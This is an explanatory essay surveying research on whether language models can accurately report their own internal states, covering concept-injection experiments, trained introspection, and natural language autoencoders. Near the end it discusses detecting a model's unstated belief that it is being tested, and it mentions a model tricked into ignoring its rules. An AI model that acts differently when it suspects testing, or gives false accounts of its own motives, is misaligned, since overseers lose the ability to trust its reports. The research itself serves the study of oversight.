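A trial counts as a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injection before mentioning the injected word, and identifies the concept correctly. Lindsey used another Claude model to judge the answers. His results first appeared in October 2025, with Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, it never claimed to detect an injection. With figures like these, a report is much better evidence than a denial. Suppose a model reports a fifth of all injections, never reports one that didn't happen, and receives an injection in half of its trials. Each of its reports will be right, but after a denial the chance that an injection occurred is still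 44%.

Lindsey tested some more mundane explanations. The injections didn't make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which counts against a general bias toward "yes." Claiming a detection might also just give the model a way to talk about the injected concept, such as dust, so Lindsey changed the prompt to make the model name a concept whether or not it claimed a detection. It still detected 18% of 50 injections. Injected random numbers had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials.

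In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean," the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed." So a concept can affect what a model writes without leading to a correct report. In another, with the injection at a later layer, the model began with a denial, wrote the word "amphitheaters," and only then reported an injection. That report fails the internality criterion because a reader could also have spotted the stray word.

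The results also depend on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Even in a successful trial, he can check only whether the model detected an injection and identified the concept. If the model adds that the thought feels "overly intense," it may have made that up.

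### Signals that don't reach the answer

The way a model produces its answer can also make its denial misleading. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model whose internals anyone can examine. As a model reads a conversation, it stores some of its calculations for reuse. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange, whose wording they had fixed, then removed the injection and asked the model about it. To detect the concept, the model therefore had to rely on its stored calculations, because the injection had ended and the text contained no sign of it.

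When the model had only a short description of the experiment, its probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Adding a document that explained how a model could have access to its earlier states raised these figures to 39.9% and 0.8%. The researchers also read off what the model would have answered at earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% near the end of the network, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

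In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detect injections best when they play the assistant persona they were trained to play. In Gemma 3 27B, they traced detection to early components that suppress later ones, which otherwise produce the answer "no." Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that when Macar's team removed the model's tendency to refuse requests, both detection and false alarms became much more common.

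| Model and condition | Detection after an injection | False alarms | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, short description | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.5 |
| Qwen 32B, with explanation | 39.9% | 0.8% | 50 |
| Gemma 27B, normal | 10.8% | 0% | No false alarms to divide by |
| Gemma 27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 8.7 |

If the prior probability of an injection is 50%, a "yes" raises it to 60% in the first row and 98% in the second. Removing Gemma's refusals makes its "yes" weaker evidence and its "no" stronger. If every answer other than "yes" counts as a "no," removing the refusals lowers the probability of an injection after a "no" from 47% to 28%. Persona training, a rival explanation of models' claims about themselves, may therefore also explain some of their denials.

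The effect of the prompt is hard to predict. The explanatory document lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. When the researchers asked Qwen a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed salient, it did best after reading meaningless filler text. It did about as well when they told it, falsely, that they had changed its weights, the permanent settings that training produces. So it seems unable to tell what they had done to it. Anyone who wants to rely on a model's answer has to test the prompt along with the model.

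Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, got a much more negative result from eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. He deleted, rescaled, replaced or added noise to parts of a model's computation while it answered ordinary benchmark questions, then asked the model whether anything had changed. For comparison, he also did runs in which he changed nothing. The two models he tested most thoroughly had an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs, where 0.5 is chance. None of the others beat chance either, although he tested them on only two questions from each benchmark.

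However, a simple classifier could use the activations to tell real changes from shams, with 95.8% accuracy in one of the two models and 75.0% in the other. After Ferrara trained one model to report this kind of change, the model correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, even though its training had included none of the particular changes in the altered runs.

One model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer was lower after a real change. The AUROC for confidence was 0.647, a weak signal but better than guessing.

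Other researchers have trained models to report injections. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that correctly named a concept that had never been injected during its training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa trained models that detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of new concepts, with no false alarms. These results show that accurate reporting is possible. But training may just have added a detector for injections, in which case the results would be little evidence about the accuracy of the models' reports on their other states.

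### Detecting that something is odd

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple." So if a model reports an injected thought about apples, the injection may have caused it to report an injection, while "apples" may be only a default guess.

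Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether the first half is really about the model's internal state. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's result with two possible answers, but both often classified the new trials as injections. When the researchers added a third answer, for manipulation through the text, Llama's answers were close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

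Singh and colleagues also re-examined some experiments without injections. Ji-An and colleagues had shown a model sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then asked it to label new sentences. They took its success as evidence that it could monitor its activations. Singh's group trained a simple classifier on only the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them, and it did as well as the model or better.

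In another experiment, the model had to judge how strongly it held a belief learned in training (the capital of France is Paris) and a conflicting one from the prompt (the capital of France is Rome). Gemma 3 27B was right about the beliefs learned in training 48% of the time, but a classifier that saw only pairs of names like "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time. The model's success therefore doesn't show that it had any access to its own beliefs.

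Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, set a harder task. They showed a model ten words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none, keeping the text the same in every case. The model had to identify the word or answer "none." Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. Average accuracy ranged from 44% for Llama 3.1 8B to 66% for Gemma 3 12B. On trials without an injection, the models answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time on average.

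These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers kept only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Performance also depended on how they labeled the ten words. When they used the digits 0 to 9 in shuffled order as labels, Llama gave a false alarm in 87% of the trials without an injection.

Zou's team made their main advance by finding part of the mechanism. Attention heads are components that carry information from one place in a text to another. A group of 32, about 3% to 4% of all the heads in each model, affected whether the model reported an injection. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers redirected these later heads to a different word, the model tended to report that word instead. This is good evidence that the report depends on the internal change, because a general sense that something is odd wouldn't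 determine which word the model chose.

### What counts as introspection?

Zou's team counts the detection of an internal anomaly as introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria. Singh's team requires more, so the two teams disagree partly about how to define introspection.

Comsa and Shanahan, quoted by Lindsey, define a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. Song and colleagues objected that this definition is too broad. Suppose a model infers from its own earlier answers that a user has tricked it into ignoring its rules, and reports this. Its internal state caused those answers, so the report qualifies, but anyone with the transcript could have reached the same conclusion. Song and colleagues require the report to come from a process more reliable than any that an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same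 amount of computation.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behavior better than a different model trained to predict it, and they argued that models have privileged access to themselves. Song's team replied that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. Once they controlled for similarity, they found no further advantage. A woman might likewise predict her identical twin's choices unusually well because the two are alike, without any access to her twin's mind.

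Singh's team thinks even privileged access isn't enough. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate, and an outsider who saw only the text couldn't match its accuracy, but it works like an engine's overheating light. They want evidence that one state in the model represents something about another state.

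A report often only needs to work like a warning light to be worth relying on. A driver needs the light to depend on the engine's temperature, whether or not the car represents itself as hot. If the light also comes on whenever the weather is warm, she has less reason to trust it. The misleading prompts in Singh's experiment are therefore a problem for trust on any of these definitions. The stronger requirement, that a system represent its own state, matters more for claims about self-awareness or consciousness, which Lindsey's experiments don't try to settle.

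### Learning to describe one's own choices

Detecting an injection is an artificial task, and a report of what guides a model's decisions would be more useful to people. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines by giving fixed weights to five features, including noise and price. The weights were random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense, and the training data contained only choices.

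The researchers then compared the weights the model reported with the weights that its choices implied. They call the correlation between them faithfulness.

| Stage of training | Choices match the intended weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model already chose well but described its choices badly. Its reports later became accurate, although nobody had trained it to give them. In a separate conversation, the model couldn't see its earlier choices, so it wasn't inferring the weights from its own behavior there. The researchers didn't find this delay in Gemma 4 31B, and some smaller models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

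The researchers looked for a sign of this difference inside the network. They built 32 pairs of models and trained each pair on a new character. One model in each pair reported its preferences accurately and the other didn't. For each model, they estimated which components mattered for choosing and which for reporting, and compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate models, both tasks depended most on the same layer, but in the inaccurate ones, choosing depended most on a later layer than reporting did.

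If a similar measure worked elsewhere, developers could use it when they can't check a report against the facts, as with the reporter in the diamond example, but it needs more testing first. All the accurate models started from the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so the measure may partly reflect other differences between the stages. The preferences also belonged to invented characters, and the results might differ for a model's reports about its own motives.

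### Confabulation in people and models

People also give confident but false accounts of their own minds. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants looked at two photographs and chose the more attractive face. The experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Many participants didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in 1977 that people often make up explanations of their behavior.

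Lindsey ran an experiment on language models resembling the photograph experiment. He asked a model which word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread," as its answer. He then asked whether the model had meant to give that answer. It usually replied that the answer was an accident.

Next, he injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then claimed more often that it had meant to answer "bread," and gave a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the concept after the answer didn't have this effect. So the model's claim about its intention depended partly on its earlier internal state, as the grounding criterion requires. But the reason it gave was false, because the concept was present only through the injection.

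Johansson's participants were wrong about what they had chosen, and Lindsey's model was wrong about why it was thinking of a word, yet both gave explanations that sounded natural. A plausible reason is therefore poor evidence of self-knowledge in people and models, even when some simpler part of the report is correct.

### Translating activations into English

Researchers at Anthropic have tried to translate a model's activations directly instead of relying on its answers. Their method, natural language autoencoders, uses two modified copies of the model. One turns a set of activations into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. For three Claude models, the method recovers about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

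Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. A cloakroom ticket with the number 47 gets the right coat back without describing the coat. Similarly, the first copy of the model could write "the model suspects a trick" whenever the activations record that a prompt is neatly formatted, and the second copy could learn to rebuild those activations from that phrase. The autoencoders' developers take steps to keep the descriptions readable, but a readable description can still be false.

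One use of the method is to find out whether a model believes it is being tested when it doesn't say so. Anthropic's researchers showed that the internal state interpreted as this belief differs between tests and real use and responds to changes in realism. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would behave the same way.

The best evidence for such descriptions comes from interventions. In one case, the description of a model's activations partway through a couplet mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit." The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which is evidence that the described state influences the rhyme. In another case, they changed a description from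 "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized," and the model's answers changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the answers but think it could be a representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward certain answers, rather than a belief.

### Which self-reports to trust

There is now some evidence that a model can accurately report an unusual change in its processing, but only for models and prompts that researchers have tested with both real and sham changes. A "yes" is usually stronger evidence than a "no." The support is weaker for the model's claims about which concept changed, or where. Atkinson's results support numerical reports of learned preferences in one artificial setting. These experiments give little reason to believe a model's account of its feelings or motives, or its statement that it believes it is in a simulation.

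Interventions also have limits. An injection creates a state that may never occur in ordinary use, and the injected numbers may also represent something the researchers didn't intend. Singh's misleading prompts showed that an intervention alone doesn't rule out every rival explanation. But an intervention can show that a report doesn't depend on the state it describes, whereas using a model's self-reports to confirm their own accuracy is like checking Roxanne's gauge against its own readings.

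A developer could test "I'm unsure of this answer" in the same way. She would look for activations that occur with wrong answers, then raise or lower them while keeping the question the same, and check whether the expressions of doubt and the errors change together. She would include sham runs, and ask a second model to predict the errors from the same questions and answers. If the second model predicts them as well as the first model's expressions of doubt do, without seeing the activations, she learns nothing from those expressions that she couldn't have learned from the text.
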